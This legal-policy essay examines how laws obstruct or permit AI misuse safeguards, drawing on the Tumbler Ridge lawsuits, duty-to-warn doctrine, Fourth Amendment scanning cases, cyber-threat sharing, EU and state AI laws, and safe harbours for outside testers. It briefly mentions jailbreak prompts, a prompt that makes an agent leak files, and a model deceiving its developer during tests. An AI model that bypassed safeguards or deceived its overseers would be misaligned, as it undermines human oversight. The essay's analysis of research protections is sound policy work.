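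Some claims fall outside the hosting exemption. In its *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025, the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use the exemption to escape its duties under the GDPR. An anonymous user had posted a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court expected the marketplace to identify advertisements containing such sensitive data before publishing them, so in this case the host risked liability by not screening.

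Article 18 also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, OpenAI would have to report such a suspicion about a European user even if the case did not meet its own threshold for a referral. Article 7 does not remove this duty. It also does little to protect a chatbot provider from liability for the model's own answers, because the hosting exemption covers what users supply.

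### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI's safeguards found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack, and that is now the main evidence against the company. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the account was banned after it was used to discuss gun violence, and that some of OpenAI's safety staff had urged the company to alert the authorities. The article adds that the Wall Street Journal revealed the ban shortly after the attack.

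Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, alleging that they failed to notify the police and aided and abetted the shooting. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty people who were at the school during the attack filed similar complaints on 2 September. By November there were 41 lawsuits, including claims by the British Columbia government and the local school district.

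The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the shooter a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Canadian police. The September complaints also allege that the company's public relations side, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denied that public relations played any role. No court has ruled on these claims.

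OpenAI first tried to move the cases, arguing in September that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raised questions about the province's police, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under the province's rules. The choice of court therefore affects how much a misjudged referral costs a company.

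On 18 November OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all the claims. It argued mainly that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The court has not ruled on either argument.

### Did monitoring create the exposure?

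The claim about the missing warning arises largely from OpenAI's own screening. If OpenAI had never scanned its users' chats, no employee would have read the shooter's, and the plaintiffs could not say that the company knew of the danger and kept quiet. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It can hardly make that argument about an account that it had flagged, reviewed and banned.

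Other parts of the Tumbler Ridge cases do not depend on monitoring. The plaintiffs also complain about what ChatGPT told the shooter, and those answers would be just as damaging if nobody at OpenAI had read them at the time. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called the chatbot's responses "a central issue" when she ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

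A provider that stopped scanning to avoid learning of dangers could still learn of them from people's reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's complaint in a separate case. She says that she reported a user who was stalking her, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but neither followed it up nor restricted the account.

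Keeping records also exposes a company to later reviews and public disclosure. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. A company that had not flagged any messages would have had none to review. Corley's order will also release to the public conversations that OpenAI wanted to keep sealed, except for the parts about making weapons and explosives.

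Under American negligence law, a person who volunteers to protect others and does it carelessly is generally liable only if this increased the danger or if someone relied on the protection. OpenAI's ban probably did not make the attack more likely, and the police in Tumbler Ridge were not counting on the company to warn them. OpenAI can therefore argue that screening alone gave it no duty to the victims.

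The rules of evidence also offer some protection. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria because, as O'Leary explained, a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later improvements like this to prove that a company was negligent earlier. Without that rule, lawyers might tell a company to keep a bad threshold until the trial was over. The rule may not cover O'Leary's further statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today, since that is a judgement about the past decision.

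### Should knowledge bring a duty?

The families' argument starts from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to McIntyre.

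The point about licences is correct, but it only partly answers the families' argument. People normally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence, and *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient. If a user confides in a chatbot for months, and trained staff then read the conversation and conclude that people may die, the reasons for the exception apply at least in part. The company may be the only one that knows of the danger, and making a phone call takes little effort.

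However, a therapist has met the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer sees only text that may be fiction, anger or a joke. California has also narrowed therapists' duty since 1976. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can satisfy the duty by trying to warn both the victim and the police. A court that imposed the duty on OpenAI without these limits would treat the company more harshly than California treats therapists. OpenAI's new criteria already go further than California's law, since they allow a referral even when the user has not discussed a target.

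Section 230 does not clearly prevent such claims. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a company that allegedly knew two men were using its modelling website to find victims, because her claim was about the company's failure to warn her, not about anything posted on the site. The court noted that the company had not learned about the men by monitoring posts, so it is unclear whether a company that had could also be sued.

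A duty to report only the threats a company actually knows about gives companies a reason not to screen for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten users of a chatbot commit serious violence in a year after discussing it with the model. A provider that screens conversations finds eight of them in advance. Its reviewers refer six to the police and wrongly decide not to report the other two. If courts award $20 million for each known threat that a provider failed to report, this provider pays $40 million. A competitor that never screens pays nothing, even though it reports no one to the police.

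If courts also held providers responsible for threats that reasonable screening would have found, the competitor would owe 8 × $20 million = $160 million, and screening would cost less than not screening. A company that chose not to know does not deserve better treatment than one that looked and made a mistake, so the families' moral argument supports a broader duty than their best evidence suggests. But the broader duty would push every provider to read more private conversations and to report doubtful cases. If finding those eight people took 5,000 reports to the police, most of the users the police questioned would have done nothing wrong.

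The duty could instead require only careful judgement. A provider would then owe damages if its reviewers ignored plain warnings or if managers overruled the reviewers for publicity reasons, but not if a reasonable decision turned out badly. Under that standard, the disputed facts about OpenAI's internal discussion would determine whether it was liable.

### Compelled scanning and the Fourth Amendment

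A legislature could order providers to scan for dangerous users, but in the United States such an order might make it harder to convict users identified by the scans.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search. It restricts a private company only if the company acts as the government's agent, so an email provider that searches customers' attachments without a warrant can usually pass what it finds to the police. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to railways that tested their workers for drugs and alcohol under federal rules. The Court upheld the tests because they served railway safety, but it has been much less willing to excuse searches that mainly gather evidence for the police.

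In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email as known CSAM. AOL closed the account and forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a government body or at least acted as a government agent, because Congress had given it special powers and required companies to report to it. NCMEC had therefore carried out its own search without a warrant when it opened items that AOL had not examined.

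Ackerman still lost because the trial court found that NCMEC had acted in good faith under the law as people then understood it, and the appeals court agreed in 2020 that the evidence could be used. This good-faith exception becomes harder to rely on once courts have clarified the law.

Later courts disagreed about how much the police may open without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four attachments to known images, but no Google employee had looked at them before a police officer did. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the officer needed a warrant and threw out the conviction. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had accepted similar evidence because a hash match is so reliable. A classifier that flags a chat as a possible murder plan is much less reliable, so the police would have a weaker argument for reading an unreviewed chat without a warrant. Having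 an employee read the chat first can therefore help a prosecution, although many users dislike human review.

Providers have mostly kept their status as private searchers because federal law requires them to report the CSAM they find but not to search for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit relied on this distinction when it ruled that Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user for their own reasons. A law that compelled scanning would remove this distinction, and defendants would argue that every provider had become a government agent searching without a warrant.

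They would not always succeed. A court might find a particular search reasonable, and judges usually admit evidence that officers gathered while relying on a statute that no court had yet struck down. Convictions from before such a ruling might therefore survive, but later ones would be at risk. Courts have also not settled how much privacy users can expect in a chat with a company's own software, since a participant in a conversation may normally report it.

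Lawmakers can avoid much of this risk by requiring companies to report only what they find. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats on their platforms and should not regulate themselves. A duty like the one for CSAM would fit his proposal, though it would again give providers an incentive to find nothing. A duty to block dangerous answers creates fewer problems, because a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions protects people even if nobody is prosecuted.

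The federal Stored Communications Act can also give communications providers a reason to hesitate before warning the police, because it restricts what they may disclose about their users' messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. OpenAI cited the Act when it tried to keep the shooter's chats sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and hold that it does not apply, providers will have less reason to hesitate, but users will also lose a protection against disclosure.

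### Warnings between companies

The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around OpenAI's ban by opening a second account. A banned user can also move to another company's chatbot, where the staff don't know what the first company found. A provider that warns its competitors about a user may be sued for defamation if the warning is wrong, and privacy law may restrict what the warning can contain. If competitors agree to refuse the same customers, their agreement may look like an illegal boycott.

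The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed these worries for computer attacks. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* explains that the Act expressly allowed companies to monitor their own networks, take defensive measures and share signs of an attack with each other and the government. The Act protected companies that did so from civil lawsuits. It also exempted the sharing from antitrust law, though it did not exempt price-fixing or boycotts disguised as security work. Before sharing, a company had to remove personal information that it knew was not directly related to the threat.

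Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Sharing information remained legal in many cases, but Morrison Foerster warned that companies faced more legal risk, particularly when sharing with one another. On 12 November Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) notes that the Act lapsed again until President Trump signed a further renewal on 3 February.

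The February law applied retroactively from the first lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This helped companies that had risked sharing warnings during the gaps, but not a company that had stopped in October on its lawyers' advice, because the warnings it held back were probably stale by February. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan.

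In September a stopgap bill moved the expiry date of the cyber information-sharing law to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech.

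Even while the Act is in force, it covers only some warnings about AI misuse. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the data in it. The definition excludes actions that merely violate consumer terms of service.

| Warning that one AI company sends another | Likely position under the 2015 Act |
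|---|---|
| Address of a server that controls malware written with a chatbot | Covered |
| Prompt that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files | Probably covered, since it attacks the confidentiality of data |
| Prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus | Doubtful, since the danger is to people and not to a computer |
| Name of a user who described a planned shooting | Not covered |

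The third warning is the hardest to classify. A company could argue that any jailbreak defeats a security control and so compromises the model's integrity. But the Act defines security controls in terms of protecting a system or its information from harm, and a model that answers a forbidden question may otherwise work normally. The user may also only have broken the provider's terms.

Companies can share much of this information without the Act. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The legal risk is fairly low if companies exchange a jailbreak prompt and each decides for itself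 how to respond. Section 230(c)(2) may also protect a developer that gives others a filter against the prompt, as long as the filter is not a way to harm a rival.

Sharing users' names is riskier than sharing their prompts. If five companies close a woman's accounts because one of them mistook her crime novel for a plan to commit a real crime, she loses access to most of the best models and may never learn why. American defamation law generally protects honest warnings between people with a common interest, but a company would have to defend its good faith in court. Companies that receive a warning could each review the woman's account themselves, which would protect her better than a common blacklist. But each company would then know about the suspected danger, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' argument would apply to that company too.

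## How AI rules can leave room for safeguards

Legislators and regulators in many areas of law have repaired rules that blocked safeguards, mostly with one of eight legal devices. The devices differ mainly in who decides whether a company may use a safeguard, and whether they decide before or after the company acts.

| Device | Example | Who decides, and when | Test | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
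| Explicit permission | Using ethnic data to test AI for bias in the EU | The company, before it acts; a regulator may check later | No other data would do | No fixed date |
| Statutory defence | Testing image models for CSAM in Britain | A minister authorises the tester beforehand; a court applies the defence afterwards | The tester and the offence fall within the regulations | No fixed date |
| Safe harbour | Blocking suspected robocalls in the US | The phone company first; the regulator or a court after a complaint | Reasonable analytics and a quick way to correct errors | No fixed date |
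| Security exception with a necessity test | Restricting rival services on phones in the EU | The platform first; the European Commission can overrule it | Strictly necessary and proportionate | When the need ends |
| Time-limited derogation | Scanning messages for child abuse in the EU | Legislators, in advance; each company chooses whether to scan | The purpose and conditions in the text | 3 April 2028 |
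| Pre-approved changes | Updating AI medical devices in the US | The FDA, before sale; the maker checks each change | The change fits the plan and passes its tests | With the device's authorisation |
| Enforcement discretion | Checking children's ages in the US | The regulator, in advance, though it can still bring a case | The conditions in its statement | Whenever the regulator withdraws it |
| Savings clause | Protecting encryption in a bill on children's chatbots | A court, after a dispute | Whether the law would otherwise forbid or require the measure | With the law |

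### How the devices fail

A savings clause gives the least protection, because it only affects how courts read the law that contains it. The SAFE KIDS Act, the US Senate bill in the last row, rules out any reading that would make a provider weaken its encryption, but another law could still require the provider to do so.

An explicit permission gives the most protection, since a lawyer can cite it before the company acts. But conditions that are too strict block part of the safeguard again. Vague conditions, like the diligence that the EU's Digital Services Act expects of hosts, mainly deter firms that want to obey the law, because they avoid anything the permission might not cover, while firms looking for an excuse choose whichever reading suits them.

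Legislators set expiry dates on permissions so that someone has to review the evidence before renewing them. But the EU's derogation ended in a dispute over its scope, and the American law on sharing information about cyber threats has lapsed twice since September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. A law could keep the review and avoid gaps by extending the permission for six months whenever legislators miss the deadline. No similar provision can make enforcement discretion reliable, because the regulator can change its mind.

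Safe harbours encourage excessive blocking because they shield the company from liability for mistakes that still harm the people it wrongly blocks. American phone companies therefore have to respond to complaints within 24 hours, and British banks that delay a payment must cover the interest and charges.

Security exceptions are the easiest to use as a pretext, because the company that invokes one may also gain from it. The *Enigma* case, in which one security firm blocked another's products, shows how hard it is to tell whether a company is blocking a real threat or a competitor. A necessity test helps only if someone other than a competitor applies it.

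Legal provisions that allow safeguards only with advance approval can fail because of delay. A testing defence protects no one until a minister has authorised a tester, and a maker can get advance approval only for repairs it foresaw.

These devices therefore suit different purposes. A statutory defence with advance approval is justified for material as dangerous as CSAM. For urgent repairs, rules should either approve certain changes in advance or require developers to report them afterwards. Monitoring happens every day and affects every user, so it needs explicit permission and a safe harbour for honest mistakes. Enforcement discretion works best as a stopgap while legislators write firmer rules.

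### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find. The Act has no general clause protecting companies that do this in good faith. Its savings clause, Article 2(7), leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force, with specific exceptions such as one for bias testing, so those laws could still block some safeguards. A provider that searches chats for weapons requests therefore needs a legal basis under them. The AI Act's duty to reduce risks is probably too general to provide one. The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a reason for processing data, but the duty does not mention chats.

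The EU AI Act comes closest to a good-faith clause in its rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are trials supervised by a national authority. Under Article 57, authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. If the data protection authority took part in the supervision, the participant is also protected from fines under data protection law. A company could develop a misuse classifier in a sandbox, but the protection does not cover everyday use after the trial, and participants remain liable for harm to others.

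Article 5 of the EU AI Act could block a badly designed safeguard. It bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban should not apply to a classifier that reacts to a request for nerve gas instructions, because the classifier relies on what the user did. The ban might apply to a system that suspended people because their age, country and reading habits resembled those of past offenders.

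### State laws and federal bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenues exceed $500 million. It also bars developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the exception covers only statements, it would protect a developer that honestly but wrongly wrote that its filter stops weapons requests, but not one that suspended 300 innocent users by honest mistake.

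Some definitions make testing easier. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report first. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, the developer does not have to report an incident. Developers may also redact public documents to protect cybersecurity and public safety, so they do not have to reveal to attackers how their filters work.

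California's law also bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop their safety staff from warning the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law would probably not protect an employee who warned the police about one prospective gunman, as some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to do before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

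The law could delay a safeguard because a developer that departs from its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, if the framework requires a committee to approve every change to the filters, an engineer who installs an urgent fix without approval breaks the framework, even if the fix protects users. The developer can avoid this by including an emergency procedure, and it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to the framework. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

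Two other provisions leave existing obstacles in place. The law preserves all other legal duties and remedies, including the wiretap claims that make monitoring risky. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If an agency's contract required an unfiltered model, as GSA's first draft clause might have done, California could not penalise the developer for omitting filters it had promised in its framework.

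The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote that state's RAISE Act along similar lines. It has the same exception for statements and the same duty to follow one's own framework, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It exempts academic research at New York's universities only from the act's duties, so it does not protect a professor who breaks a company's terms to test its model. A new state office may write further rules on reporting and publication, but the act does not let it override privacy laws or contracts. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

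Congress has not passed a comparable law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump. Companies cannot use such an accord to exempt themselves from a law that prevents them from deploying safeguards.

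The main bipartisan proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California also uses, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, as well as duties that depend on the developer's size, including independent audits. An earlier draft by the same two members would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A single standard would spare developers duplicate paperwork, but it would help them monitor misuse only if it also displaced state wiretap laws, and nothing in the sponsor's description suggests that it would.

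Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Such rules would need an exception for controlled tests, since testing whether an agent attacks other systems requires giving it something to attack. In October another House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That would make a safe harbour for careful screening more valuable, because each missed threat could cost developers more.

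The SAFE KIDS Act would create other obstacles besides its limits on crisis data. Providers could use age-estimation data only to estimate age. If an estimate suggested that an adult was running an account in a child's name, the provider arguably could not use it to investigate sexual exploitation. Providers would also have to assess risks before releasing a "materially different feature or version" to children. A filter that only adds refusals probably would not count as one, but the bill has no emergency exception that would remove the doubt. Complying with the bill would not be a defence under other laws.

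### Safe harbours for outside testers

Companies' own terms can also block safeguards. AI providers commonly forbid users to bypass a model's protections, which makes sense against criminals but also restricts researchers who want to report weaknesses in those protections. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven developers and proposed that companies offer outside testers a legal and a technical safe harbour.

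A company offering the legal safe harbour would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under laws against computer hacking or bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, and researchers could defend their conduct in court. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time made each company the sole judge.

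Under the technical safe harbour, the company would also make reasonable efforts not to suspend a researcher's account. This is harder to apply, because a weapons request looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a terrorist, and the provider may have to decide within minutes. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a suspended researcher could appeal under published criteria.

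The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. Their evidence on how much research the companies' terms prevent comes from conversations with colleagues. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who never started such research, so the size of the problem is unknown. A company's promise cannot protect anyone from prosecution, for instance over illegal images.

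OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

In 2024, the US government refused AI researchers an exemption from the law against bypassing technical locks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. But the Copyright Office removed some of the legal doubt by explaining that using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around request limits do not by themselves break that law. Companies can still close the new account, and the separate law against hacking may still apply.

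The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal, and the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, the company chooses the evaluators, using published criteria, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories also may not train models on evaluators' prompts and the resulting answers without the evaluators' permission. This protects the evaluators' research but could delay a fix if an evaluator refuses permission.

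In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on the Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers. Companies that adopt it authorise good-faith testing, promise not to sue, relax some of their terms and support researchers if others sue them over authorised work. The announcement includes no promise to keep accounts open. The safe harbour also covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a shop whose assistant runs on another firm's model cannot authorise an attack on that model. HackerOne advises people who disagree about good faith in security research to look to common best practices, but this leaves open who decides.

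### A search for weapons requests

Suppose a chatbot provider keeps its users' conversations for 30 days. It builds a new classifier to detect requests for help with weapons that could kill many people. The provider wants to run the classifier on the stored conversations and immediately suspend the accounts it flags.

In the EU, the provider could probably rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, but the stricter rules on sensitive data and group chats would still stand in its way. In the United States, it might face wiretap claims, and some contracts might require notice before a suspension. The following clause would remove these obstacles:

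> A provider may use software to search conversations it lawfully holds for requests for help in making or using a weapon that could kill many people. It may suspend an account at once if it reasonably believes that someone is using the account for that purpose. These permissions override contracts and laws on confidentiality and data use if the provider meets five conditions. First, it must search and keep only the data it needs, and use the results only to act on such requests and improve the search. Second, it must have a trained person review each suspension within two days, and lift the suspension if the belief no longer seems reasonable. Third, it must tell the user what kind of conduct led to the suspension and how to appeal. Fourth, it must apply the same criteria to every customer, including competitors. Fifth, it must log each search and suspension, let an independent auditor inspect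 the log every year, and publish the number of mistaken suspensions. A provider that meets these conditions is not liable for a reasonable mistake, and is not treated as knowing what a conversation contains merely because software searched it. The permissions end after five years, or after six if the legislature has not voted on renewal by the end of the fifth.

The clause contains an explicit permission, a safe harbour and an expiry date. It does not let the provider start storing chats that it has promised to delete. It uses "may" rather than "must", which helps the provider remain a private searcher under the US Fourth Amendment. Only EU legislators could override EU rules this way, and only Congress could override the rules of every US state.

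Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest provider has 10 million accounts, 500 of which belong to people seeking such weapons. Its classifier detects 90 percent of these, or 450, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, or about 1,000. The provider may suspend all 1,450 at once, although most of their owners are innocent. If a reviewer can assess 50 accounts a day, the provider needs 15 reviewers to finish within two days. A provider with five reviewers could search a third of the accounts at a time, or suspend only the clearest cases before review. The clause works here, although about 1,000 innocent people lose access to their accounts for up to two days.

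Another provider of the same size is careless. Its crude keyword list catches 300 of the 500 offending users but also suspends 10,000 innocent ones, and its staff take two weeks to review the suspensions. Because the reviews are late, the provider loses the clause's protection. That may matter little for the suspensions themselves, since its terms of service may let it suspend almost anyone. But it may also make the whole search unlawful, as it would for an honest provider that finished one review a day late. That risk could deter careful firms from searching. The clause should instead remove protection only for the account reviewed late and require the provider to compensate that user for direct losses. Only repeated or deliberate breaches should end the permission to search.

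The requirement to publish mistakes also needs to cover mistakes that nobody appealed. If only 200 users appeal and 150 win, the careless provider can report that 150 of its 10,300 suspensions were wrong, or about 1.5 percent, when the true figure is 97 percent. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of all suspensions.

A provider could also use a safeguard to shut out a rival. Suppose a start-up tests its own filters with prompts about weapons and compares its answers with those of the provider's model. The provider's classifier correctly flags the account. The provider suspends it the day before the start-up launches a competing product, reviews the case on time and concludes that its suspicion was reasonable. A log showing that a university laboratory sent similar prompts and kept its account would be good evidence of pretext, but if no other customer is comparable, the log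 can't establish whether the provider's reason was genuine.

The clause therefore needs to give users a quick appeal to a body that the provider neither employs nor chooses. That body could order the provider to reopen the account while continuing to block answers about weapons. The block would remove most of the danger if the provider's suspicion was right, and reopening the account would remove most of the commercial advantage if the suspicion was a pretext. The clause is also harder to abuse because its purpose is too narrow to cover measures aimed at people who build rival models.

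### The case against broad exceptions

Critics of such clauses fear that enough exceptions would leave little of the rules on privacy and equal access. Weapons are a persuasive first case, but legislators could later add drugs, extremism and copyright infringement, which also have victims. The European Data Protection Supervisor's warning about precedents also applies. Dominant companies can describe almost any rival as a security risk, and outsiders often cannot check the claim.

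This is a strong argument against a general exception for "safety" or "security", but it is weaker against a clause with one narrow purpose if someone enforces its conditions. The Supervisor objected to a law without strong safeguards, which suggests that some critics would accept a narrow exception with the right checks.

A log helps only if it records which employees read a conversation and why, and if those employees cannot alter it. Otherwise nobody could tell whether staff had searched conversations for something other than the intended purpose. Users should also be able to find out afterwards whether someone read their chats, unless telling them would harm an investigation.

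The audit has to be independent, which is difficult when the provider pays for it. The SAFE KIDS Act would bar auditors who had received any money from a chatbot provider in the previous three years, but it would also require the provider to pay for the audit. Read literally, the bill would disqualify an auditor as soon as it received its first fee. A regulator could instead collect a levy from providers, then choose and pay the auditors itself.

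Appeals protect people whom a classifier wrongly flags, but someone outside the team that suspended them should decide the appeal. Developers should publish how many conversations employees read, as well as how many suspensions were wrong, because a classifier that causes few wrongful suspensions can still expose thousands of innocent people's chats to reviewers. The public could learn this from annual totals, which wouldn't reveal the thresholds that attackers want to know.

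Other critics, such as European Digital Rights, would still object, because they want searches limited to individual suspects. If the same rule applied to AI providers, the classifier in the example could not run, because the provider has no suspects until it has searched. Logs and audits cannot resolve that disagreement, so legislators have to decide whether the danger is serious enough to justify software searching everyone's chats. The case is much stronger for weapons that could kill many people than for ordinary breaches of a provider's terms.
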